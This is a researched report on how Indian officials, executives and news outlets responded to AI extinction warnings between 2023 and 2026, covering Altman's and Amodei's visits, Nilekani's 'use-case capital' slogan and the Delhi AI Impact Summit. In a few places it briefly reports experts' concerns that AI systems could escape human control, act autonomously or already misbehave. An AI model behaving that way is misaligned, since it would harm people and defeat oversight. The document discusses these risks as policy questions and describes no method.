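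Das's Firstpost report, *Sam Altman meets PM Modi* (2023), correctly dated these remarks to the previous month. The Quint's *From Modi's Office to IIIT Delhi* gave no date and set them opposite OpenAI's proposal under the label "Flip side". Swarajya also left out the date in *AI Opportunities Before India, Global Regulation* (2023), and wrote that the government disagreed with Altman's approach to regulation. A reader could easily have thought that the minister was rebuffing what Altman had just said in Delhi. Chandrasekhar's words were milder than a rebuff, since he only declined to wait for a world body and did not oppose one.

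Chandrasekhar responded to the visit at a press conference on 9 June. He called it a good sign that a key figure in AI saw India as promising, and said that India would regulate AI "through the prism of user harm". OpenAI had proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect any superintelligence project above a certain capability, demand audits and restrict deployment. Such an agency would examine a system before the public used it, whereas a rule about user harm mainly helps once people are using a product. A country could adopt both. In the remarks reported that week, Chandrasekhar did not say whether he thought superintelligence was dangerous.

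By 12 June the minister was answering the "hopeless" remark instead. In an interview with the news site Moneycontrol, quoted in *We should not consider Sam Altman anything other than an important man in AI* (Singh, 2023), he said Altman deserved respect for his work but was "certainly not going to be the last word" on India's ambitions and did not understand the country's capabilities. He also thought India might end up building those capabilities in partnership with Altman.

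There is no record of any executive responding that week to the proposal for a world regulator, apart from the anonymous question about putting down competitors. Altman had earlier asked the US Congress for regulation, which had puzzled a writer at the weekly Open. The resulting article, *How to Preempt Responsibility*, called the request "a little unusual" and asked readers to imagine Mark Zuckerberg launching Facebook and then asking for rules.

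### Did national pride displace the warning?

If it did, coverage of AI safety should have shrunk or disappeared once the "hopeless" remark was reported. The headlines below are a selection, not a count, and appear in the order of the events they describe.

| Occasion | Report | Subject of the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Times event, 7 June | Sanyal and Lele, Business Standard | India's role in global regulation |
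| | Inc42 | Existential risk and global laws |
| | BOOM | Jobs and the risks of AI |
| | Business Insider | Altman's worry about having made ChatGPT |
| Modi meeting, 8 June | Communications Today | The meeting itself |
| | Das, Firstpost | A "United Nations of AI" and the minister's response |
| | Swarajya | Opportunities and global regulation |
| Gurnani's tweet, 9 June | Dixit, Business Today | "Hopeless" and "challenge accepted" |
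| | Singh, Business Today | The minister on Altman's importance |
| | Bhagat | Why India lags in innovation |

Regulation was the main story while Altman was in Delhi, and news agency copy spread it further. NDTV ran an Asian News International report as *ChatGPT-Maker CEO Meets PM Modi, Discusses Global Regulation For AI*, and Lokmat Times carried the same report. Mathrubhumi used much of the same text under a headline about AI's potential. The quarrel over "hopeless" spread from 9 June, as Altman was leaving for Seoul, and was much more heated. Executives argued with Altman by name, while the regulation stories mostly reported what he had said. Pride probably shortened the attention that the safety message got, but it can't have kept the message out of the earlier reports.

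The content of those reports is a bigger difficulty for the claim. Most of them were about regulation, with little on why anyone should want it, and much of that vagueness came from Altman. Prakash (2023), in *Even OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks people are going a little too crazy*, reported him telling the Economic Times audience that AI was "wildly overhyped in the short term". He meant the frenzy in Silicon Valley, and he thought people were undervaluing the technology in the long run, but a listener could reasonably have concluded that the alarm was overdone as well. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are ‘very good at doing tasks’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes his prediction from the same stage that "the world will get way wealthier". Altman also recommended a nationally funded AI effort, according to Phartiyal (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*,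 and told the students that he wanted to fund Indian start-ups.

Altman's own emphasis explains more of the coverage than national pride does. He called AI an existential risk in one sentence and spent most of two days talking about jobs, products, investment and rules. His hosts spent under three minutes on extinction and, so far as the written reports show, did not ask him how it would happen. Comparing the Indian coverage with the coverage in Seoul would test this explanation better, because Korean editors had less reason to care what he thought of Indian start-ups.

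Pride had more effect than the warning of extinction on what people remembered. In Hindustan Times' *AI Like The Wheel, Fire, Industrial Revolution, Farm Revolution* (2025), the paper's editor-in-chief, R. Sukumar, opened an interview with Altman by asking about the controversial remark on Indian models rather than existential risk.

The proposal for global oversight also lasted, though without the reason Altman had given for it. An article in Business Today's 9 July 2023 issue, *AI Regulations: No Time to Lose*, began with his tour. That month India's telecom regulator suggested a global agency for the responsible use of AI. In an unsigned editorial shortly before the G20 summit in September, Telangana Today called this "broadly in line" with Altman's approach and welcomed India's push for a global framework. The editorial grouped the concerns about AI into privacy, bias and intellectual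 property.

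## Mid-2023 to 2025: the answer that India has nearer problems

Nandan Nilekani, co-founder and chairman of the IT services company Infosys, said that India would become the AI "use-case capital" of the world, a phrase that became the slogan of the development-first reply. He already had experience bringing a technology to a whole population, having led the creation of Aadhaar, the digital identity system that covers more than a billion Indians.

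People were making this argument before the slogan appeared. Half a year after Altman's visit, Nilekani and Bhojwani (2023), in *Unlocking India's Potential with AI*, predicted that India would have more daily AI users than any other country before the end of the decade. Their first reason was that India needs AI. They pointed out that about one in four Indians cannot read or write, and would struggle with even a simple welfare form. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister who had answered Altman that summer, made a similar argument. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms Chapter 4* (2024) quotes him as saying that the government did not want only to compete over generative models, and would also focus on "real-life use cases" in healthcare, farming and translation.

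### The "doomsday prophets" remark

Nilekani gave the use-case speech in Bengaluru on 7 May 2024, at an event called "Making an Adbhut India" (*adbhut* means wonderful), hosted by People+ai, part of a nonprofit he backs. He said India was not in the arms race to build the next large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and should use existing technology to solve its problems.

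He also questioned the motives of the people issuing warnings. "A lot of these doomsday prophets are essentially protectionists," he said, according to an agency report in Northeast Herald's *India aims to be the AI use-case capital of the world*. He accused them of wanting to stop others from building models so that they could "make all the money for themselves". In this self-interest reply he made no claim about India's needs, although Indian commentators associate him with the development-first reply.

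It is unclear whether he was talking about extinction. Northeast Herald introduced the quotation as a jab at talk of AI's "extinction effect". Organiser's *Future of AI in India* (2024) described his targets as people who spread fear about harm and disappearing jobs. The Business Guardian's *Nandan Nilekani* (2024) had him dismissing doomsday predictions about AI's "impact", which could mean extinction or these lesser harms. Inc42's *India Needs To Prioritise Citizen-First AI Models, Says Nandan Nilekani* left the remark out. BQ Prime's *Nandan Nilekani Says India To Be AI Use-Case Capital Of World* also left it out and made him sound much milder. It reported him saying that the chatter about AI doomerism had quietened, that AI still needed responsible handling, and that the industry should regulate itself under something like a doctor's Hippocratic oath.

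The accusation is somewhat persuasive when aimed at companies that ask for licensing, as Altman had in Delhi, but not when aimed at the academics who signed the 2023 extinction statement. It is also odd coming from Nilekani, who was telling Indians not to build large models anyway. Most likely he cared about access, because a country that builds on other people's models needs them to stay cheap and open, and rules against releasing powerful ones would hurt it.

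### How far Indian business agreed

Nilekani repeated the argument on 23 October 2024 at a summit that Meta held in Bengaluru. He said India's goal was "not to build one more LLM" (Abrar, 2024, *India holds immense potential in shaping future of AI*). The big companies could spend $50 billion each, he said, and Indians would use the results to make new things. He described a farmer in Odisha asking a WhatsApp bot for advice in Odia, and imagined AI helping 200 million children read better. He also warned against regressive rules that might stifle innovation.

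This started a quarrel, which Outlook Business' *New Tech Debate* traced to the Meta summit. Critics replied in Outlook Business' *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models* that building a useful model took ingenuity more than endless money. ProductGeeks' newsletter *Dear AI Founders from India* complained that the head of Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services company, had said much the same as Nilekani, and noted that both men came from the services business. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model a few months later, NDTV's *DeepSeek shows why Nandan Nilekani is right* argued that scale and capital would still be problems for building models in India. Gaurav Munjal, founder of the education start-up Unacademy, drew the opposite lesson: "If China can do it, we can also do it."

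The disagreement was about who should build the models. When the government invited proposals for Indian foundation models in January 2025, it asked bidders to name uses that would address social problems at scale. People who rejected Nilekani's advice on models could therefore still adopt his language about what AI was for, and in that limited sense his position became standard.

### What Nilekani said in 2025

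In April 2025 Nilekani called for a "reality check" on AI at Carnegie India's technology summit in Delhi. Entrepreneur India's *The hype levels are unprecedented… we need a reality check on AI* quoted him describing the hype as "unprecedented". He gave examples of how hard it is to put AI to work: products were late, government departments would not share data, and an error rate of one or two percent could damage a company's brand. IANS's *India scaling up its AI mission, says Nandan Nilekani* reported that he told Indians not to worry about their lack of large models.

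A technology can be slow to reach a ministry in Delhi and still be dangerous, so this argument is different from the reply that extinction is implausible. Nilekani also said that "for the first time, we intend to place trust in non-human intelligence" to make decisions. Hinton or Bengio might have begun a warning with that sentence, but Nilekani used it to argue that adoption would be difficult because people forgive human drivers for hundreds of thousands of deaths and will not forgive an autonomous car for one.

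Nilekani made the "dystopian" remark on 31 July 2025, at an Asia Society event in Mumbai. The Week's *AI will lead to concentration of wealth power* (2025), a news agency report, gives the fullest account. He described a future in which AI does all the work and people play video games on the beach while the government pays money into everyone's accounts (a universal basic income). "I don't agree with the vision that these guys are propounding," he said, presumably meaning the Silicon Valley executives who promote it, and he called it "a dystopian idea". He said AI should "amplify the human potential" instead.

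Nilekani objected to people living idly on a state allowance, and the report doesn't mention extinction. He also didn't say that machines could never do all the jobs. More surprisingly, he conceded that AI would concentrate wealth and power in a few hands and said "we can't fight that", a concession that Business Today's *AI's power imbalance* (2025) put in its headline. The Center for AI Safety, which issued the extinction statement, counts concentrated power among the severe risks of AI, so he agreed with it on this point, except that he thought resistance was useless.

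The reports of Nilekani's October 2024, April 2025 and July 2025 speeches by Abrar, Entrepreneur India and The Week contain no view on whether AI could kill everyone. Anyone who cites him against the extinction warnings is relying on the May 2024 remark about protectionism or inferring his view from his priorities. Those priorities were stable, and The Week's *Nandan Nilekani flags AI backlash risk calls diffusion of technology a necessity* (2026) shows him still using the slogan in February 2026, when he appeared with Amodei in Delhi.

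The reply that India should put development first depends on three assumptions that its speakers seldom state. They assume that the danger is distant, that attention is limited, so concern about extinction comes at the expense of clinics and schools, and that India, which trains no frontier models, has little influence over the outcome.

### LeCun's visit and the distance of the danger

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the most authoritative case to Indian audiences against alarm about AI. He spoke at IIT Madras in Chennai on 22 October 2024 (Raman, *Visit of Yann LeCun*, 2024), at the Meta summit in Bengaluru on the 23rd and at IIT Delhi on the 24th. In Bengaluru he said that AI "is not going to dominate us or take over humanity". At IIT Delhi, according to India Education Diary's *AI to Empower, Not Threaten* (2024), he again dismissed the fear of machines dominating people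 and said that better AI was the safeguard against misuse.

LeCun gave his fullest explanation in *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), an interview with the IIT Madras magazine Shaastra. Asked why he was more optimistic than Hinton, a friend of 40 years, he said he thought Hinton was wrong on two counts. First, he argued that LLMs lack the architecture for intelligent behaviour, because they take a fixed number of computing steps to produce an output, whereas reasoning means searching among possibilities for as long as the problem requires. Second, he said that smarter entities "do not necessarily take over" from less smart ones, adding with a laugh that "it is not the smartest among us that is the chief."

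The point about architecture was already weaker than it sounded. OpenAI's o1, released the month before, could work longer on harder problems by writing out more reasoning. LeCun was also describing a limit of one design, and he was working on its replacement. He told Shaastra that researchers would know in six or seven years whether they were on a good path to animal-level intelligence, and that with luck human-level intelligence would follow "within the decade". That is too soon for a government to leave the matter to a later generation, although LeCun had no reason to find the date alarming because he did not expect a takeover.

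LeCun's remark about chiefs is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically leads to power. But the cleverest person in an office is only slightly cleverer than the boss, cannot make copies of themselves, and usually wants roughly what other people want. People who warn of extinction worry about a system for which none of this is true. His comparison to working with clever assistants assumes that the assistants will stay helpful, which is the point in dispute.

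Coverage of this visit did mention an AI takeover, but in the form of reassurance. NewsX's *Meta's AI Vision* opened with LeCun's statement that AI would not dominate humanity, and added his view that the best systems were not yet as intelligent as a four-year-old. Abrar's headline was about India's potential, with the denial of a takeover in the line below. NDTV's *India's Role Significant In Evolution Of AI* (2024) led with India. Only Paul's *An open mind* (2024), in The Telegraph of Kolkata, discussed Hinton alongside LeCun and mentioned that Hinton had repeatedly warned of existential threats. Paul also noted that Meta had a commercial reason to give its models away, since wide use would make its products the industry standard. That interest is relevant to LeCun's reassurance too, because Meta would have had to change its strategy if governments had decided that powerful models were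 too dangerous to release openly.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out nearer harms?

Western critics also made the argument about scarce attention. A *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the argument's prediction about people.

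Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

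Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the pair tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

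| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
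| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Most of the ratings for immediate harm rose slightly, when they should have fallen if extinction talk crowded out other worries. In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction thought the impact of immediate harms would be smaller. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

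Hoes did not set out to defend the people who issue the warnings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reproduces the study's announcement, which called their concern "sci-fi doom".

These results are good evidence against the crowding-out claim for Americans and Britons who have just read a few headlines, but no Indians took part. The Indian version of the claim is about ministers' time and public money, which may be scarce even if newspaper readers can worry about several risks at once. A civil servant who spends a week on frontier AI policy can't spend that week on crop insurance. But nobody has shown that such displacement happened in India on any scale, and the news count by Allaham and colleagues suggests that there was little extinction coverage to cause it.

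Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. This is a further reason to doubt that talk of extinction draws the public's attention away from other problems.

### Samdub on use cases as hype

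The development-first reply also assumes that attention not spent on extinction will go to the poor. Mila Samdub, a visiting fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, doubted this in *India as the “AI Use Case Capital of the World”* (2025). Samdub called the talk of use cases "a particularly Indian species of technology hype", meaning an inflated promise that helps the people who make it get things done. American hype relies on an artificial general intelligence that might threaten humanity and is always said to be imminent. The Indian kind seems more reasonable because it is about farmers and schoolchildren.

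Samdub's best evidence is about where investment goes. A 2024 survey covered more than 120 Indian generative AI start-ups, which had raised over $1.2 billion in five years, and 70% of them served only business clients. Agriculture was not among their five main sectors. Education and healthcare were, but Samdub suspected that those start-ups were selling to the middle and upper classes, while conceding that the data could not show whether this was true. One venture capital report called the poorest billion Indians "unmonetizable". Samdub also looked up Jugalbandi, a widely publicized 2023 chatbot from Microsoft and IIT Madras that told villagers about government services in their own languages. Samdub found no usage figures and no news of it since that year, and its website no longer worked.

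Meanwhile, according to Samdub, the slogan also made the government look modern and benevolent, gave software companies a reason to collect data from new users, and helped foreign technology companies justify their presence in India. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had taken up Nilekani's phrase.

Samdub's figures weaken the contrast between a speculative danger abroad and practical benefits at home, because in 2025 many of the benefits were speculative too. The survey does not prove that the use cases will fail, since a state or a charity can pay for services to farmers that investors will not fund, and one abandoned chatbot is even weaker evidence. None of this supports the extinction warnings, which Samdub regards as another kind of hype.

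### A country that does not build the models

India trained no frontier models in these years. Nilekani drew the natural conclusion in Mumbai, saying that the forces at play were "much bigger than any of us" and that Indians should do what they could within their own "zone of influence".

This is a sensible guide to dividing up effort, since an Indian engineer can probably do more for literacy in Bihar than for safety at a laboratory in San Francisco. But it is not a good reason to ignore the danger, because people who cannot steer a technology are still exposed to it. If someone used an American model to design a pathogen, the disease would reach Mumbai by air within days, and a system that had escaped human control could do harm in India as easily as elsewhere. The use-case strategy adds to this exposure, because the more welfare offices, hospitals and farms run on a few foreign models,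 the more damage a hidden flaw in one of them could do.

India also has more influence than the argument allows, because OpenAI and Anthropic both want to please its government. Altman returned to Delhi on 5 February 2025 for a public conversation with Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for information technology. He said that India was OpenAI's second-largest market and that the number of users there had tripled in a year. Amodei came in October to announce Anthropic's first Indian office. The government can set conditions for both companies, for instance by asking to see safety tests before it buys their products for public services.

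The published accounts of both visits are about business. In reporting Altman's conversation, Outlook Business' *Sam Altman In India* led with his prediction that the cost of AI would fall tenfold in a year, and Business Today's *'India incredibly important market for AI'* (2025) led with India's importance as a market. ThePrint's agency report, *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw meets OpenAI’s Sam Altman, discuss collaboration*, was about chips, models and applications. Man's World India's *From 'Hopeless' To Hopeful* (2025) drew seven lessons from the visit, including start-up founders' demands for lower prices and Altman's new enthusiasm for Indian models. None was a warning of catastrophe, though Altman had told an audience in the same city in June 2023 that AI was an existential risk.

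Amodei had also signed the extinction statement. On 10 October 2025 Nilekani hosted a dinner for him in Bengaluru, with 35 to 40 guests from Indian technology companies. The dinner was off the record, but Storyboard18's *Inside Nandan Nilekani’s Koramangala dinner for Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that some guests recalled a conversation about AI's "disruptive potential", its benefits for health and education, and Anthropic's decision to sell mainly to businesses, which Amodei put down partly to safety. Kunal Shah, who had questioned Altman in 2023, was among the guests. The article does not mention anyone asking Amodei about extinction.

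Amodei met Modi in Delhi the next day. The official account, narendramodi.in's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei meets Prime Minister* (2025), covers Anthropic's expansion and a fivefold rise since June in Indian use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Modi's own post, on PMIndia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei meets PM* (2025), praised "human-centric and responsible" innovation. The agency report, carried by Free Press Journal as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Meets PM Modi* (2025) and by The Morung Express as *Anthropic CEO meets PM Modi, discusses India’s role in shaping responsible AI*, opened with the phrase "responsible AI", as did Kannan's Deccan Herald story, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei meets PM Modi, discusses AI and its future*. The phrase can cover anything from biased loan decisions to human extinction. Inc42's *PM Modi Meets Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* focused more on a possible deal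 with Mukesh Ambani's Reliance Industries.

Later that October the Future of Life Institute published its statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. It is unclear how Indian newsrooms reported it, or whether any of Nilekani's dinner guests responded. The guests could have supported it without giving up the projects Nilekani had described, since a bot that advises farmers in Odia does not need superintelligence. LeCun had made a similar point to Shaastra when he said AI did not have to reach human level to transform the world. A ban would have hurt India later, because Nilekani's plan relied on the big companies to keep spending and supplying better models.

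## February to August 2026: the Delhi summit and its aftermath

On 26 January 2026, three weeks before the Delhi summit, Dario Amodei published a 38-page essay called "The Adolescence of Technology". Coverage of his visit to India the previous October had been about offices and usage figures, but Indian outlets led their reports on the essay with its warnings of danger.

Storyboard18's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei flags civilisational risks from rapid AI advances* summarised his warnings at length. Amodei thought something like a "country of geniuses" in a data centre could exist within one or two years, with tens of millions of AI systems outperforming the best human minds at nearly every cognitive task. He worried most about biology, because AI could give a malicious person the skills of a trained virologist. He also expected heavy job losses, and wanted simple regulation that imposed as little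 burden as possible. The article quoted only Amodei, so readers did not learn whether any Indian scientist or official agreed with him.

Hindustan Times staff reporter Mathur (2026) told the paper's Mumbai readers in *Dario Amodei doubles down on risks from AI* that the essay described "multifaceted dangers". The weekly Open wrote in *Humanising Intelligence* that "everyone is reading" it. The magazine was impatient with "doom-mongers" and called talk of apocalypse a familiar alarm, raised whenever something new threatens people's sense of security. But it admired Amodei, calling him "not a doomsayer", and accepted his points that AI systems already misbehave and that terrorists could use them for attacks on the scale of 9/11.

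Amodei had signed the 2023 extinction statement, so the magazine distinguished him from the doom-mongers by his tone more than his beliefs. He was optimistic, built the technology, and asked other builders to be honest about it. In 2023 an Open writer had found it "a little unusual" that Altman, another builder, was asking for rules.

### From "AI safety" to "secure and trusted AI"

The India AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi in the third week of February, was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Governments met there to discuss existential risks from frontier AI. In *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Carnegie India, Tejas Bharadwaj counted how often each summit's declaration referred to AI safety.

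| Summit | References to AI safety | What participants agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 15 | Governments would test new models before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 14 | Sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 | 6 | A statement on sustainability, human rights and inclusion, without the United States or Britain |
| Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | Thirteen companies would publish data on how people use AI and test their models in more languages |

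The last column is better evidence of a change than the word count, since a zero could simply reflect the Delhi signatories' choice to write of "secure and trusted AI". One of the summit's seven working groups was even called "Safe and Trusted AI" and proposed a shared collection of testing tools for developing countries. But a company could keep both of its Delhi promises while building a system that nobody could control.

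Other governments had begun this shift before the Delhi summit. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute in June 2025. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, noticed the move away from safety in Paris and thought it reached its "logical conclusion" in Delhi. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* attributed the new emphasis to fear in much of the world that economic barriers, regulation or unsuitable products would shut people out of AI.

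The new wording also attracted more signatures. Ninety-two countries endorsed the declaration, including China, Russia, Britain and the United States. The commitments were voluntary, so the countries gave up little by signing. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the summit that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to a BBC report on the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline.

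Carnegie India had advised one of the working groups, and on 11 December 2025 it hosted an official pre-summit event in Delhi. There its director, Rudra Chaudhuri, summarised for the news agency ANI the Indian case against rules based on fear of superintelligence. Discussions in the United States and China often revolved around superintelligence, he said in New Kerala's *India's AI Advantage* (2025), while India was interested in what AI could do now for "farmers, patients, and students". He said 16 million farmers already received AI advice on their crops, in 19 or 20 languages. He called regulation "obviously important" but did not think the government wanted to impose it while the technology was still developing.

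The phrase "fear-driven regulation" is the agency's, and Chaudhuri's quoted words are milder. He was mainly describing the government's preferences, which he seemed to share. The farmers are a good reason not to burden crop advice with heavy rules, but a weaker reason to oppose rules on superintelligence, which a crop service does not need. Waiting for a technology to develop before regulating it is sensible when mistakes are small and reversible, but people who warn of extinction deny that this is true of AI.

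### What the guests said about catastrophe

Stuart Russell, who had signed both open statements in 2023, gave the plainest extinction warning of the week. He told the agency AFP on 17 February that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He described the risk that AI systems would take control, with human civilisation as "collateral damage". He also said that the heads of the main AI companies wanted to stop racing but could not stop alone, because investors would fire them, and that some had told him this privately. If he was right, the warnings are less likely to be only a sales pitch, though nobody else can check what was said in private.

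NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026) is AFP's report, and NDTV noted that its staff had changed only the headline. The Indian angle comes later in the story, where Russell said that the country's back-office jobs were ripe for replacement.

Researchers who shared his view also met at side events. Peer (2026), in *International researchers warn of loss of control due to Open Claw*, reports that when a moderator at one of them asked who believed there was at least a ten per cent chance that humanity would lose control of AI, almost every hand went up. Jaan Tallinn, an investor and co-founder of Skype, told the meeting that the risk was that everyone would die. The vote shows what people who attend AI safety meetings believe, but it is little evidence of what the summit's other guests believed.

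Yoshua Bengio came to Delhi to present the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, at the Canadian embassy. Police had closed roads for visiting dignitaries, and he spent 45 minutes at a roadblock. He then gave the talk over a blurry video link so that he would not miss dinner with Modi, Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside India's AI Impact Summit*.

In his speech on 19 February, Modi compared AI to nuclear power, which had shown both destructive force and positive uses, and said that people must "keep the command in our own hands" (official English text, PMIndia, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). He later said that some people see fear in AI and speak only of it, while others see fortune. "India does not see fear in AI," he said. "India sees fortune in AI."

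Modi therefore did not deny that AI could be dangerous. He assumed that people could stay in charge by deciding to, and compared AI to satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the choice to the driver. The comparison does not address Russell's worry about systems that have aims of their own and could resist human control. Modi also said that sharing code openly would let millions of young people make it safer.

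Altman gave a reason to doubt that when he spoke a little later the same day. He warned that very capable biological models would be openly available and could help people create new pathogens, according to *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), a transcript from the digital policy site Digital Watch. He thought the first versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and again called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the danger he described was mostly political. He feared that one company or country would control the technology and make totalitarian rule permanent.

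Amodei said less about danger in his keynote than in his January essay. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026) records him listing autonomous behaviour by AI models, misuse and job losses in a single sentence. He then offered to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks, which would let the Indian government check such claims for itself. He saw an even stronger opportunity in studying AI's economic effects together. He also announced Anthropic's new Bengaluru office and a partnership with Infosys, and described projects in farming, health and education. Neither he nor Altman mentioned extinction in his keynote.

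Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had also signed the extinction statement, warned in interviews about people who turn useful technology to harm and about increasingly independent systems that might do things their designers had not intended. Yann LeCun, who had by then left Meta, disagreed about how close these dangers were. He told the summit that human-level AI was still years away and complained of "overblown expectations", according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026).

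That afternoon more than two dozen company heads joined Modi for a two-hour session. Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026) summarises it as mostly promises of investment, training and wider access. But Nikesh Arora of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks wanted kill switches for AI agents and said that someone must be accountable for what the agents do.

### What the coverage led with

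Indian readers could easily find the warnings, but they appeared among a lot of other news. A page from Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists nine headlines from 17 February and the following morning. One is "AI Arms Race Risks Human Extinction, Warns Top Researcher", probably the AFP interview with Russell. Others cover the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw's apology for the first day's problems, an attack on the government by the Congress party's president, and Sundar Pichai's arrival in Delhi.

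ANI led its report on Modi's speech with his contrast between fear and the future. New Kerala's *PM Modi* (2026) carried that report, with the nuclear comparison further down. ANI led its report on Altman's speech with his compliment to the hosts. The headline of New Kerala's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026) does not mention that he had just predicted superintelligence within a few years. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) instead led with his request for a global regulator.

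Outlook Business covered both India's importance and Amodei's worries in the headline *India Has Central Role to Play Amid Challenges Around AI's Potential Misuse* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's headline for a story credited to Bloomberg, *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*, focused on Hassabis's warning.

ANI also interviewed less famous guests. In New Kerala's *India's Crucial Role in Uniting World on AI Governance, Says Global Expert*, Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs a project on global AI risks at a Canadian research centre, discussed the dangers of uncontrolled superintelligence. New Kerala's *AI Could Be Humanity's "Final Invention," Warns Expert at India Summit* had the warning in its headline. The agency was willing to distribute such remarks, but less inclined to lead with them when the speaker had also praised India.

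Some commentary directly addressed whether AI can be controlled. Ram Madhav, a politician in Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), quoted Stephen Hawking's view that AI's long-term effect depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". Madhav presented the summit's motto, "For the welfare of all, for the happiness of all", as India's response, but the motto only states a good aim for AI and doesn't help control it.

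### Amodei and Nilekani on one stage

Between the two keynotes, Amodei spoke with Nandan Nilekani, whose "use-case capital" slogan had defined the development-first reply since 2024. Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, moderated. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) is one of the few records of a public discussion about AI between a leading Indian executive and someone who has warned that it could cause human extinction.

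Matthan began by asking Amodei why he expected such capable machines so soon but thought society would take much longer to feel their effects. Amodei answered that there was a "duality" between what the technology could do and how fast it spread. He said companies were slow to adopt it and developing countries were even slower. Even if the technology stopped improving, he said, its economic impact "could be much greater than it is".

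Nilekani agreed, and said that getting a technology to a billion people was "a different ballgame" from inventing it. He cited Aadhaar and India's digital payment system, UPI, as evidence that the country knew how to do it. He called this spread diffusion, and said it depended as much on institutions, policy, trust and negotiations with established businesses as on the technology.

Matthan then raised Amodei's January essay and asked whether the global south might have "a different calculus on the risk-reward ratio" because it had so much to gain. This is a stronger version of the development-first reply than most Indian speakers had offered, because it holds that a poor country may reasonably accept more danger even if the danger is real and near. Where many children die of treatable diseases, delaying useful technology also leads to deaths.

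Amodei agreed that the benefits might be bigger in the global south, but said the risks were still real. He mentioned authoritarian governments and economic displacement, and said of the need to keep AI systems safe, predictable and under control, "That affects everyone in the world." A country can choose to take more risk with its own economy to grow faster, but a risk of human extinction also falls on every other country, and the growth would be worthless if extinction happened.

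His earlier remark is also relevant here, though nobody on stage made the connection. If today's models could already do far more for the economy than they do, then much of what Nilekani wanted for farmers and patients did not depend on building more dangerous ones. India would lose something if frontier development slowed, since better models are easier to use and perhaps cheaper, but it would lose less than Matthan's question implied.

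Matthan next asked Nilekani, as the father of a mature technology, for his advice to the father of an adolescent one. Nilekani warned that AI was in both a race to the top and a race to the bottom, and that the race to the bottom was faster. He said there would be a backlash if people saw AI only making deepfakes and raising their electricity bills. Business Today's *White-collar worker resentment could wreck AI* (2026) quoted him as saying that blue-collar resentment had led to the "train wreck of globalisation" and that white-collar resentment would lead to "the train wreck of AI".

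Nilekani was worried that the public might turn against AI, whereas Amodei's essay was about the harm AI might do to people. The difference matters for policy because Nilekani's remedy, spreading useful AI faster, could win over office workers in Pune but would not make a system easier to control, and might make it harder to withdraw later. He did list guardrails among the things diffusion requires.

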